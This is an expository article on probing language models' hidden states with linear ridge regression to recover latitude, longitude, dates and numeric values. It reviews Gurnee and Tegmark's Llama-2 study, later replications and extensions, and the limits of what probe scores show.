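# Probing language models for places, dates and numbers

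## What a probe reads and what it could show

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal activations carry. In a simple case, a researcher gives a language model only the name of a city, "Los Angeles". While predicting the next word, the model computes a list of several thousand numbers. The researcher copies the list, multiplies it by a matrix with two columns, and gets two numbers close to 34 and −118, the latitude and longitude of Los Angeles in degrees. The researcher had already fitted the matrix using the model's activations for other places and their known coordinates. The model learned from text, and nobody trained it to output coordinates.

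Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for tens of thousands of places, and for dates, using Meta's Llama-2 models. One view is that results like theirs show only that a language model contains many superficial statistics about which words appear near which names. The other is that training on text has produced an internal model of the world, and the matrix picks out part of it.

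### From a name to a hidden state

A language model processes text as tokens. Its tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into fragments. Names usually take several tokens. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, split 97% of a large set of place and personal names into more than one token, with a median of three.

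A lookup table supplies a starting vector for each token. The layers follow one after another, and each adds something to every token's vector. In slightly simplified form, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the step from one layer to the next as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention block, which moves information between token positions, and m(ℓ) is the output of its feed-forward block, which transforms each position by itself. The vector h(ℓ) that a token has after layer ℓ is its hidden state, also called an activation. After the last layer, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a probability for every token that might come next.

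The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers, so a three-token name produces 99 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, counting the starting vectors, and researchers have to choose which to probe. They usually choose the last token of the name, because these models process text from left to right and the hidden state for "Los" contains nothing from "Angeles". The last token's starting vector is the same whatever came before it, so information from the earlier tokens has to arrive through attention in the layers. Researchers commonly fit a separate probe at each layer to see how the score changes with depth.

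### Fitting the linear map

A researcher runs n names through the model, takes one hidden state per name from a given layer, and stacks these as the rows of a matrix A, with n rows and d columns (d is 4,096 in the example above). The known coordinates form a matrix Y with n rows and two columns. A linear probe is a d by 2 matrix W, fitted so that AW is close to Y. The fitting changes only W, not the language model.

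Ordinary least squares would pick the W with the smallest squared error. With thousands of columns, many of them correlated, this tends to go badly. The solution requires the inverse of AᵀA, which is singular or close to it, and the weights swing wildly to fit accidents of the training names. Ridge regression puts a price on large weights. It minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and the answer has a closed form, which Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, credits to Hoerl and Kennard in 1970:

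W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that the researcher sets. Adding λ to the diagonal of AᵀA raises every eigenvalue by λ, so the inverse exists. (The formula has no constant term. The usual remedy is to subtract the column means from A and Y before fitting and to add the means of Y back to the predictions, which keeps the constant out of the penalty.)

Hastie also works out how the penalty affects the fit along each principal component of the training states, the directions along which they vary most. Ridge multiplies a component's contribution by s²/(s² + λ), where s is the component's singular value, a measure of how much the states vary along it. With λ = 100, a component with s² = 10,000 keeps 99% of its contribution, one with s² = 100 keeps half, and one with s² = 1 keeps about 1%. So a ridge probe relies more on the directions in which hidden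 states differ most from name to name. If a model stored latitude along a direction where its states hardly vary, a probe with a heavy penalty could miss it.

Training error can't be used to choose λ, because it is always lowest with no penalty. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the probe on every training name but one, predicts the missing one, repeats this for each name, and keeps the λ with the smallest total error. Ridge regression has a shortcut that avoids the n separate fits. K-fold cross-validation, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes for the same purpose, leaves out a block of names at a time. Gurnee and Tegmark used the leave-one-out method, and so did Barenholtz, who tried 29 values from 0.01 to 100,000 on the same places and people. A wide grid is sensible because a best value at the end of the range probably means the range was too short.

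The score that matters comes from held-out names, which played no part in fitting W or choosing λ. For each target,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose the held-out cities are Oslo, Rome and Lima, with rounded latitudes of 60, 42 and −12. Their mean is 30, and the squared deviations from it add up to 2,808. If the probe predicts 50, 45 and 0, the squared errors add up to 253. This gives a high R² of 0.91, even though the prediction for Lima is off by 12 degrees, or more than 1,300 km. Predicting the mean for every city would give an R² of 0, and placing every city on the equator would give −0.96.

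The probe is kept linear because a more flexible one, such as a small neural network, can learn part of the task itself, even though it might predict better. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised. They fit the same probe to random labels, which it can get right only by memorising, and subtracted that score from its score on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones, so a good score from a nonlinear probe may reflect the probe more than the hidden states.

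### Static word vectors

Researchers used word vectors well before large language models existed. A static word vector is one fixed list of numbers per word, often 300 of them, learned from which words occur near it in a large body of text. The skip-gram version of Word2Vec, introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), learns vectors by using each word to predict the words within a certain range before and after it. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, instead fitted vectors to counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other. Both methods give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, and the differences between vectors can represent relations. In the stock example, which the newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* brought up in response to the Llama-2 study, Paris minus France plus Italy gives a vector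 close to the one for Rome. Such vectors are still in use. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained a new English set on Wikipedia, newswire and part of the Dolma corpus.

They are blunt instruments. Barenholtz gives the example of "sharp", which has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". A name of several words gets the average of their vectors, so word order drops out, and the 31 Washington Counties in the United States all share one vector. (An entity vector avoids this. It belongs to one identified person or place, and training draws on the text and links around that entity's encyclopedia article.)

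Static word vectors are a good comparison because they are crude. A name is represented by looking up the vectors for its words and averaging them, without a network processing the name. If ridge regression on these vectors predicts latitude fairly well, that much of the information was available from fixed word associations, and only the margin by which hidden states do better needs further explanation. Probing arguably began with static vectors. Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on them.

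### Presence, arrangement and use

Suppose the probe works and the held-out R² is high. What has the researcher learned? Belinkov notes that authors have taken good probe scores to mean several different things, often without defining them. For places, dates and numbers it helps to keep three claims apart:

- **Presence:** the hidden states carry information about the quantity.
- **Arrangement:** the model lays the items out as a map, a timeline or a scale.
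- **Use:** the model draws on the information when it produces its output.

A probe's score on held-out data is direct evidence of whether the network contains the information, provided there is a baseline to compare it with. Zero is too low a baseline, since Belinkov reports that probes can decode a significant amount even from networks with random weights. A low score is weaker evidence of absence than a high score is of presence, because the information may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

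Arrangement is harder, and Gurnee and Tegmark raise the difficulty against their own result. Imagine that a model has a separate yes-or-no feature for each country: one direction that is on for French places, another for Peruvian places, and so on, all of equal length and at right angles to one another. There is no map here. France is exactly as far from Belgium as it is from Peru. But a probe can still set its latitude weights to

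w = 46·u(France) − 9·u(Peru) + …

with one term per country, where u is the country's direction (of length 1) and the coefficient is the country's latitude. Every French place then comes out at 46° north and every Peruvian place at 9° south. The geography sits entirely in w, and it got there from the coordinates in the training data.

A probe that reads only which country a place is in could still score very well. Barenholtz tested a predictor that receives each place's true country and returns the average position of that country's training places, and it reached an R² of 0.96 on latitude. A high R² on randomly held-out places is therefore possible even if the model has no map. A block holdout, which leaves a whole country or century out of the fitting, gives better evidence. If a probe fitted without any French places still puts them between Spain and Belgium, separate country features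 cannot explain the result, though Gurnee and Tegmark concede that features for larger or overlapping regions might. Another test is to subtract a country's average position and check whether the probe still puts its northern towns north of its southern ones.

Neither test shows whether the model uses the information. Probing measures whether information is available, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the difference between availability and causal use as well established. A hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. For some philosophers, use also matters to whether a system "represents" something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria for representation, one of which is that the system uses the information to perform the task.

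Evidence that a model uses the information a probe reads has to come from intervention. The researcher changes the hidden state while the model is running, by removing the component that the probe reads or by swapping in the component from another input, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, that supports the claim that the model uses the information, but an unchanged output is harder to interpret because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

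Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how much the features a probe reads can differ from those the model uses, though their probe was for truth rather than place. They studied a linear probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked these features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" answer responded to them. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features. Two or three would be expected by chance, so the probe was picking up something relevant, but most of the features it weighted heavily were not among the 200 that most affected the answer. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high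 only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

A model could also use information about places without representing how they are arranged in space. For example, it could routinely use a town's country to pick the right language or currency.

All this suggests an order of work. The first step is to fit the probe and score it on held-out names, because the later steps matter only if the information is present. The second is to run the same regression on static word vectors and check the country or century averages, to see how much of the score is left for the language model to explain. The third is to explain the shape by finding which words indicate a place or period and whether co-occurrence patterns would produce a line or a circle without an underlying map. Intervention comes next, partly because it needs a target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends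 probes mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. Conclusions come last and should go no further than the evidence. Authors disagree about what a "world model" requires, but a high R² with no block holdout and no intervention supports only the claim that the information is present.

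## Reading places and dates from Llama-2

Most later work on places and dates follows the procedure that Gurnee and Tegmark published in 2023 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They released their data and code, so others could repeat and vary the study. Many of the mistakes that can occur in such a study happen before any fitting starts.

### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark built three lists of places and three of dated items. Their world list draws on DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and mixes cities with lakes, islands and buildings. The United States list adds counties, zip codes and colleges. The New York list comes from the city government's register of points of interest, which covers schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The dated lists cover people who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD; songs, films and books released from 1950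 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

If a model's training data didn't cover a place, a low probe score reflects missing knowledge rather than the way the model stores geography. The researchers therefore kept only world places and artworks whose Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views over three years. For historical figures, they took the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, judging fame by the person's index number in the Wikidata database, which they admit is imperfect. The list has 37,539 people, while 350 for each of 300 decades would give 105,000, so most decades fell short of the quota, presumably the ancient ones. Many headlines could come from any year, so the researchers kept only those from the first ten pages of the print edition and from five news desks, and dropped any with a question mark.

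The scores therefore apply to fairly well-known names. English Wikipedia also covers English-speaking countries more heavily, and the United Kingdom has far more railway stations on the list than any other country. A probe could learn an association between stations and Britain that has little to do with coordinates.

Ambiguous names are the next problem. When several US cities or counties shared a name, Gurnee and Tegmark dropped them all unless one had at least twice the population of the next largest. They put creators' names in front of titles, as in "Stephen King's It", because "It" alone would be too ambiguous. About a quarter of the world places ended in a state or province, like "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe on the last token would have read the word "Iowa", so they reordered the name to "Iowa's Dallas County". This only partly fixes the problem, because attention can still carry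 the state forward to "County". Some names stay ambiguous however they are worded. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, reused the world list and give the example of Fully, a town in Switzerland. A corpus search for the name will mostly find the adverb.

Gurnee and Tegmark then split the names into training and test sets, which risks leaking information from one to the other. If nine Stephen King novels are in the training set and a tenth is in the test set, the probe can use the link to King to date the tenth. They therefore put all of a creator's works on the same side of the split, and did the same with New York locations that belong to one complex, such as a university or an airport. Their default world split does not keep places in the same country together, though they ran separate tests that left whole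 countries out.

### One activation per name, one probe per layer

The researcher feeds each name to the model alone, after the marker that opens every Llama-2 input, and saves the last token's hidden state from every layer. Llama-2-70B, the largest of the three models in the study, has 80 layers, and the hidden state at each layer has 8,192 numbers. The world list alone therefore yields about 26 billion numbers, or 52 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.

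Gurnee and Tegmark also tried putting a prompt before each name, such as a question asking for the latitude and longitude or the release date, or a hint that a place was in New York. These prompts made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by an amount that surprised them. Writing names in capitals also lowered the scores, though by less, probably because it changes how the tokenizer splits them. The only change that clearly helped was adding a full stop to headlines and probing that instead of the last word. The last word of a headline may have little to do with its date, and the model seems to summarize the sentence at the full stop.

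The layer matters much more than the wording. Probe scores climbed smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Barenholtz repeated the study with the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, and also probed the starting vectors, before any layer had run. The last token's starting vector alone gave an R² of 0.49 for latitude, 0.56 for longitude and 0.31 for year of death. By layer 24 of 32, these scores had risen to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78.

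If a researcher fits a probe at every layer and picks the best one by its score on the test names, that score is partly luck, because it is the highest of 32 or 80 tries. Barenholtz avoided this by choosing the layer using part of the training data. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted every layer and used a fixed point 60% of the way through each model for their main comparison.

### What the probes recovered

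These are the R² values at that depth on held-out names. The last column is for an MLP probe, a small neural network with one layer of 256 units.

| List | Names | 7B, linear | 13B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
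| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Artworks | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

For comparison, static word vectors score between 0.42 and 0.59 on the world places and historical figures. Results are weakest for New York, which is unsurprising for a list with entries like "Borden Avenue Bridge". The largest model also made its biggest relative gain there, and Gurnee and Tegmark take this as a sign that a big enough model could form a detailed map of a single city.

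The MLP probes scored at most 0.02 higher than the linear probes on any list with any model, and sometimes scored lower. Gurnee and Tegmark call this strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that a linear probe can decode them. The weaker claim is better supported, because the MLP probes may have had too little data to find a nonlinear representation, if one exists. An MLP probe on Llama-2-70B has about 2.1 million weights, while the world list supplies about 31,700 training names. On headlines with the 7B model, the MLP probe scored 0.467 and the linear probe 0.564, which looks like overfitting.

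Even the linear probe has enough weights to fit chance patterns in the training data. On the 70B model it has 8,192 weights per coordinate, while the world list provides fewer than four training names per weight and the New York list is half as long. As a check, Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the hidden states to their k largest principal components and refitted the probe. As k grew, the rank correlation, which measures only whether the probe gets the order right, rose much faster than R². They conclude that the top dozen or so components contain the rough order and that the probe needs the other weights to convert the model's own scale into degrees or years. The first few components mostly separated types of item, such as cities from natural features, which helps explain why two or three were not enough. Barenholtz found that 300 components of Llama-2-7B gave 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude,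 almost as good as using all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state.

### Model size and training data

Scores rose with model size on all six lists. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which scored well below Llama-2. They suspect the difference comes from the training data, since Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. That is a reasonable guess, but the two families differ in other ways, and nobody trained the same model on both amounts of text to test it. When Barenholtz repeated the experiment, Llama-2-7B scored 0.87 on coordinates and 0.78 on year of death, within 0.01 of the published values, while Pythia-2.8B scored 0.74 and 0.70.

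Godey and colleagues extended the comparison to smaller models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and found that even tiny ones gave recognisable world maps. Size was not the only factor, since BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times as large.

Larger models also have wider hidden states, which give the probe more columns to work with. To rule this out as the explanation, Godey and colleagues joined each hidden state to a copy of itself, doubling its width, and found slightly lower scores. This is a weak control because the copy gives the probe no new directions. Ridge regression splits every weight evenly between the two copies, which is equivalent to running the original regression with half the penalty. Giving every model the same number of principal components is a better test. With 300 each, Barenholtz still found scores of 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude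 in Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.74 and 0.78 in Pythia-2.8B, so at least this gap between families does not come from the width of the probe.

### An axis from a few seed pairs

All of this requires hidden states, which companies rarely expose for models they sell through an online interface. Some do sell embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector and are meant for search. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used only embeddings in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*.

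Their method starts from K seed pairs, each with one early text and one late text (or one western place and one eastern place). The axis is the sum of the differences,

d = Σ (late − early)

and the score of any other text c is the cosine of the angle between c and d. Texts with high scores resemble the late seeds more than the early ones. Sorting by score gives a ranking.

The seed-pair axis is a ridge probe with a handful of labelled examples and a very large penalty, although Feuerstein and colleagues stress that the method involves no trained probe. If we label the late seeds +1 and the early seeds −1, the ridge solution (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY approaches AᵀY/λ as the penalty λ grows. AᵀY is the sum of the late seeds minus the sum of the early ones, which is d. The axis has little capacity to overfit, but it gives only an order, not dates or degrees.

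They measured the order mainly with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019, with three seed pairs, voyage-lite-01 scored 0.79, which means that about nine in ten pairs of speeches were in the right order. OpenAI's ada-002 scored 0.59. They also ranked each party's speeches separately, because the two texts in a seed pair should ideally differ only in date. ada-002 then rose to 0.72 for Republican presidents and 0.80 for Democrats, while voyage-lite-01 rose to 0.87 for Republicans but fell to 0.71 for Democrats. These differences are weak evidence, since there were only around thirty speeches across the two parties. A single seed pair gave unstable rankings, and they recommend at least three.

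The controls came from a larger set, a newspaper's world news from May 2020 to October 2025, with the articles of each day averaged into one vector. They chose seeds in three ways:

- **Extremes:** the first and last days of the period.
- **Random sorted:** random days, with the earlier half as early seeds and the later half as late seeds.
- **Random control:** random days assigned to either end regardless of date.

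Random sorted seeds did much better than the random control, and with many seeds they beat the extremes. So the signal is spread over the whole period and does not depend on a contrast between its two ends. (They left the seed days out of the scoring, which matters because a seed lies towards its own end of the axis by construction.)

None of this separates time from topic, and news topics change constantly. The axis correctly ordered days between its seed dates but not days before or after them, and axes built from nearby dates worked better than one for the whole period. Feuerstein and colleagues accept the interpretation that the axis follows changing subject matter rather than a general sense of time. In preliminary tests, some signal remained after they masked years, events and people's names.

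The test on places used two seed pairs and Google's text-embedding-004. Kendall's τ was 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude, with ordinary correlations of 0.796 and 0.941. The estimated position of the Statue of Liberty was far from New York, perhaps because the statue has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

Longitude poses a further difficulty because it wraps around. They built separate axes for three arcs, using the most-viewed cities from the Llama-2 world list, and obtained τ values of 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.848 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle, but three separately fitted axes can't show that the arcs join up. The texts they embedded also included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the input already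 contained much of the information about each city's longitude.

### Newer models, other languages and images

A probe can avoid the break at the date line with different targets. Two islands on either side of it may be 20 km apart, yet their longitudes are close to 180 and −180, and a probe for degrees has to pull them to opposite ends of the scale. The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* replaced latitude φ and longitude θ with a point on a sphere,

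(x, y, z) = (cos φ cos θ, cos φ sin θ, sin φ)

and fitted linear probes to all three on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same world list. The average error, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles. The author had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not name their country, so the figure flatters the model and isn't comparable with the Llama-2 scores.

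*Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, April 2026) tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models on the 1,000 most populous towns in France. Its results on prompts contradict the Llama-2 study. Asking where a town is, or asking for its coordinates, gave consistently better probes than the bare name, and the request for coordinates usually worked best in French. This may be because Decoupes and Guille fitted each probe on only 100 towns and used only the last layer, where the hidden state feeds directly into the prediction of the next word. With so few examples the ridge penalty has to be heavy, so the probe relies on whatever varies most between towns, and a question about coordinates plausibly makes location a larger part of that variation. The bare name of a small French town may also be ambiguous, and adding "the city of" makes it clear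 that a town is meant.

They also found that compressing a model's weights to 4 bits always lowered its scores. Compressed models with 70 billion parameters did no better than uncompressed ones with 7 or 14 billion. Tuning a model to follow instructions lowered scores in the Llama family and made little difference in most other families.

Training on many languages has not helped so far. The multilingual XLM-R and mGPT did somewhat worse than comparable models, although Godey and colleagues expected such training to broaden a model's geographic knowledge. For time, *Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen2.5-14B write in the style of four eras, in English and in Chinese, and averaged the hidden states. In a two-dimensional projection, the eras formed a similar curve in each language. This result doesn't replicate the date probes. Four eras are few points for a curve, and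 "Old" means 450 to 1150 for English but the 12th century BC to the 3rd century AD for Chinese. The two curves therefore share a sequence of language stages but not calendar dates.

Exact dates look much harder than approximate ones. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) found no reliable representation of the year a person died in Llama or Gemma models. In a test on 233 people, a linear probe on hidden states could not separate the living from the dead in a given year, up to 30 years before or after the death. This is consistent with the high R² for historical figures. Barenholtz measured a median error of 95 years for Llama-2-7B over a range of nearly 2,800 years, which is small enough for a high R² but too large to determine whether someone was alive in 1950.

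Fine spatial detail also seems to need extra training. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used MLP probes to predict coordinates within cities. The probes' errors were lower for every model tuned with explicit locations than for its untuned counterpart.

Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, applied the same ridge procedure to photographs. They drew 5,000 images each from a Flickr collection and a set of landmarks, with at most five from any one area so that Europe and North America would not dominate. Models trained on images alone mostly averaged an R² below 0.3 across types of image. The larger models trained on images with text averaged above 0.4. They reached up to 0.8 for landmarks and street scenes but scored low for close-ups of objects. Size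 does not explain the gap, since MetaCLIP-huge, a 600-million-parameter model trained on images with captions, beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same collection without the text.

Prompts mattered here too. With no text prompt, the scores for Google's Gemma 3 fell across the later layers and sometimes went below zero. When Locatelli and colleagues asked the models to guess the coordinates, scores fell much less, and Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.88 on landmarks. An experimenter who probed only Gemma's last layer, with no prompt, would have concluded that the information was missing.

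## Reading the size of a number

Researchers fit the same kind of probe to numerals, with the number's value as the target. The digits of "571" give its value, whereas a model has to learn the latitude of Los Angeles in training because the letters of the name don't give it. This difference affects every score below. Some success in reading 571 from the model's hidden state is unsurprising, since the model need only have kept the digits or combined them into a size. It is less obvious how precisely a probe can read the value, or how the model spaces numbers along a scale.

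### Choosing the token and the target

Llama-2 uses one token per digit. Llama-3.1 has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999 and splits longer integers into several tokens. In both cases, researchers usually probe the last token, as they do for names, because the number's size isn't determined until then. After the "1" in "5714", the number so far is 571, and nothing yet shows whether another digit follows. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) points out that, for numbers up to 999,999, the model has to carry information from the earlier tokens forward to the last one.

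Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested how much of a multi-token number they could recover from the hidden state of its last token in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They recovered the token just before the last with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the token five places back. In a number that long, they could rarely recover the leading digits, which matter most for its size.

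The target is usually log₂ of the number. If the training numbers run from 10 to 10 billion, missing 5 billion by 1% is an error of 50 million, which adds 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to the total squared error. Predicting 100 for 50 adds only 2,500. Small numbers would therefore have almost no effect on a probe fitted to the raw values. With logarithms, the same percentage error adds the same amount to the total at any size.

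An error of e in log₂ means that the predicted number is off by a factor of 2^e. With an error of 1, the prediction is double or half the true number. An error of 0.033 is a factor of 1.023, or about 2.3%, and an error of 0.25 is a factor of 1.19, or about 19%. To come within 1%, a probe's error in log₂ can be at most about 0.014.

Taking logarithms helps less when the numbers span a narrow range. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) used small neural networks to predict which value Llama-2 would output next in a time series. On the series with the narrowest range, taking logarithms made no difference for the mean and median of the model's outputs, but raised the squared error for its single most likely output from 0.026 to 0.040. A probe designed to handle order of magnitude separately reduced that error to 0.015, so a poor score can result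 from the design of the probe.

### Numeracy before large language models

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, probed static word vectors and two early language models: ELMo, which builds words from their characters, and BERT, which uses word fragments. They trained each probe to predict integers' raw values, using a random 80% of the integers in a range, and tested it on the rest. For integers from 0 to 999, linear regression had a typical error of 23 with GloVe vectors, 29 with Word2Vec, 22 with ELMo and 64 with BERT, compared with 275 for random vectors. These integers have a standard deviation of 289, so GloVe's error corresponds to an R² of about 0.99 and BERT's to about 0.95.

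GloVe treats "571" as an arbitrary word and has no access to its digits, so its vectors must have picked up size from the words around each number. An untrained baseline makes it harder to credit training for a probe's success. With a more flexible probe, a character-level network with random weights had a typical error of 10, compared with 14 for GloVe, 13 for ELMo and 29 for BERT. The network's input already contained the digits in order, and its random weights preserved enough of that information for the probe to use. Wallace and colleagues suspect that BERT did badly because its tokenizer can split two numbers of similar size into very different fragments.

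All these scores are for numbers inside the training range. When Wallace and colleagues trained probes on integers between −500 and 500 and tested them on integers as low as −2,000 and as high as 2,000, every probe failed. Predictions from BERT stayed near the largest training value, and those from Word2Vec mostly fell as the true number rose.

They also tried number words, but only below 100, to keep each number to one word. The embeddings that did well or badly with digits did the same with words. A question-answering model they studied did worse with words than with digits. On questions about the largest or smallest quantity in a passage, its score fell from 68 out of 100 to 64 when they wrote the numbers up to 20 as words, and to 46 when they did this for 21 to 100.

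One early remedy was to change the notation. *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (2020) describes a version of BERT trained on text in which every number appeared in scientific notation, as a string of digits and an exponent. The exponent gives the order of magnitude, so the model doesn't have to count digits to find it.

### Sums of two- to ten-digit numbers

Large language models handle much longer numbers. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) wrote 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits. The two numbers in each question had the same length. They ran the questions through Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B and saved the hidden states from every layer. They used a ridge probe to predict log₂ of the first number from the hidden state at its last digit. They fitted other probes for the second number and, at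 the end of the question, for the answer the model was about to give. They trained the probes on 80% of the questions and tested them on 10%.

R² was high at every layer, including the first, but this is weak evidence of a precise reading when the targets span nine orders of magnitude. A predictor that uses only the number of digits, and outputs the average log₂ for that length, would reach an R² of about 0.99. Its typical error would still be a factor of 1.8. For a typical error of 1%, R² would have to be about 0.999997.

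Zhu and colleagues therefore also counted how often a prediction fell within 1% of the true number. That share stayed below 50% at every layer. In their plots for Llama-2-7B, the probe gave similar predictions for numbers of the same length at the first layer, so it was mostly detecting length. By layer 10 the predictions were close to the true values, and by layer 30 they had become noisier again.

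A control supports the view that the middle layers encode more than a number's length. For each question, Zhu and colleagues drew a random number that was not in the text but had as many digits as the real number, and trained probes to predict it. These probes could learn only the length, and they had larger errors than the probes for the real numbers. At positions before the model had read the second number, probes for that number did no better than the control, as expected.

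The value also remained readable at later tokens, though less precisely at the end of the question. In 8-digit numbers, a probe at each digit could read the number formed by the digits so far. R² held steady from the first digits to the last, but the share of predictions within 1% of the true value fell sharply.

Zhu and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of precision. The models may store numbers in a nonlinear form, or they may store them imprecisely. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, which counts somewhat against the first explanation, though 7,200 training questions may again have been too few for it. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) rejects the second explanation and attributes the imprecision to the probes. In that paper, Štefánik and colleagues used a probe built for periodic digit codes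 and identified the exact integer more than 90% of the time in most of their tests. They tested integers only up to 999, so the results are not directly comparable, but a smooth scale of size is evidently only part of what these models store.

### Two notations and real scientific text

A model could have separate scales for numerals written in different ways. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested this with questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. They used seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 11,200 pairs of 2- to 9-digit numbers, with one number in each pair written in scientific notation. As before, a ridge probe predicted the number's log₂ from the numeral's last token. They chose the best layer on validation data and scored it on separate test data.

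For Mistral-7B, one probe trained on both notations reached an R² above 0.998, with a median error of 2.3%. The median error is more impressive than the R², because digit count or exponent alone would give an R² of about 0.99 here too.

A single probe can work on both notations even if the model has no common scale for them. Suppose one direction, u, encodes size for ordinary numerals and contributes nothing for scientific notation, while another direction, v, does the reverse. A probe with weights u + v would then work on both. Training on one notation and testing on the other is more informative, and scores dropped when this was done. A probe trained on ordinary numerals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary numerals. Yuchi and colleagues point out that such probes are underdetermined, because many sets of weights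 fit one notation equally well and the training data can't distinguish which of them also work for the other. The low scores therefore show that fitting one notation isn't enough to find a shared scale, but they don't rule one out.

Scores also fell on real text. Yuchi and colleagues took 5,000 numerals from scientific papers, either in scientific notation or with a decimal point, and ran the full papers through the models. The best Mistral-7B probe had an R² of 0.51 and a median error of 19%. Both figures could hold if many predictions were close and some were far off, because the size of the largest errors doesn't affect the median. They suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces. They attribute the 2.3% on the questions to overfitting to a fixed prompt.

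Štefánik and colleagues found a similar gap. Their probe trained on arithmetic templates failed on ordinary sentences, while one trained on ordinary sentences worked on both. A probe meant to read numbers in documents should therefore be trained on documents.

Number words remain largely untested in large models. Štefánik and colleagues fitted probes to nine of the ten words from "one" to "ten", tested each probe on the word left out, and typically got five to eight of the ten right. These probes were trained on words, so they don't show whether a probe trained on "47" can read "forty-seven". Units add another complication, since 5 miles is further than 50 metres. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examines how the numeral and unit together affect a model's comparisons.

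### Even or logarithmic spacing

The gap between 1 and 2 is the same as the gap between 999 and 1,000 on an evenly spaced scale, but almost 700 times as large on a logarithmic one. All the probes that Zhu and colleagues trained predicted log₂ of the number. "Linearly" in their paper's title means that the logarithm can be recovered with a linear map, but the title suggests that they found even spacing, and later authors have sometimes read it that way.

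A probe also cannot settle whether a model spaces numbers linearly or logarithmically, because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions and may allow a linear readout of both n and log n. The spacing has to be measured from the hidden states themselves, without fitting them to a target.

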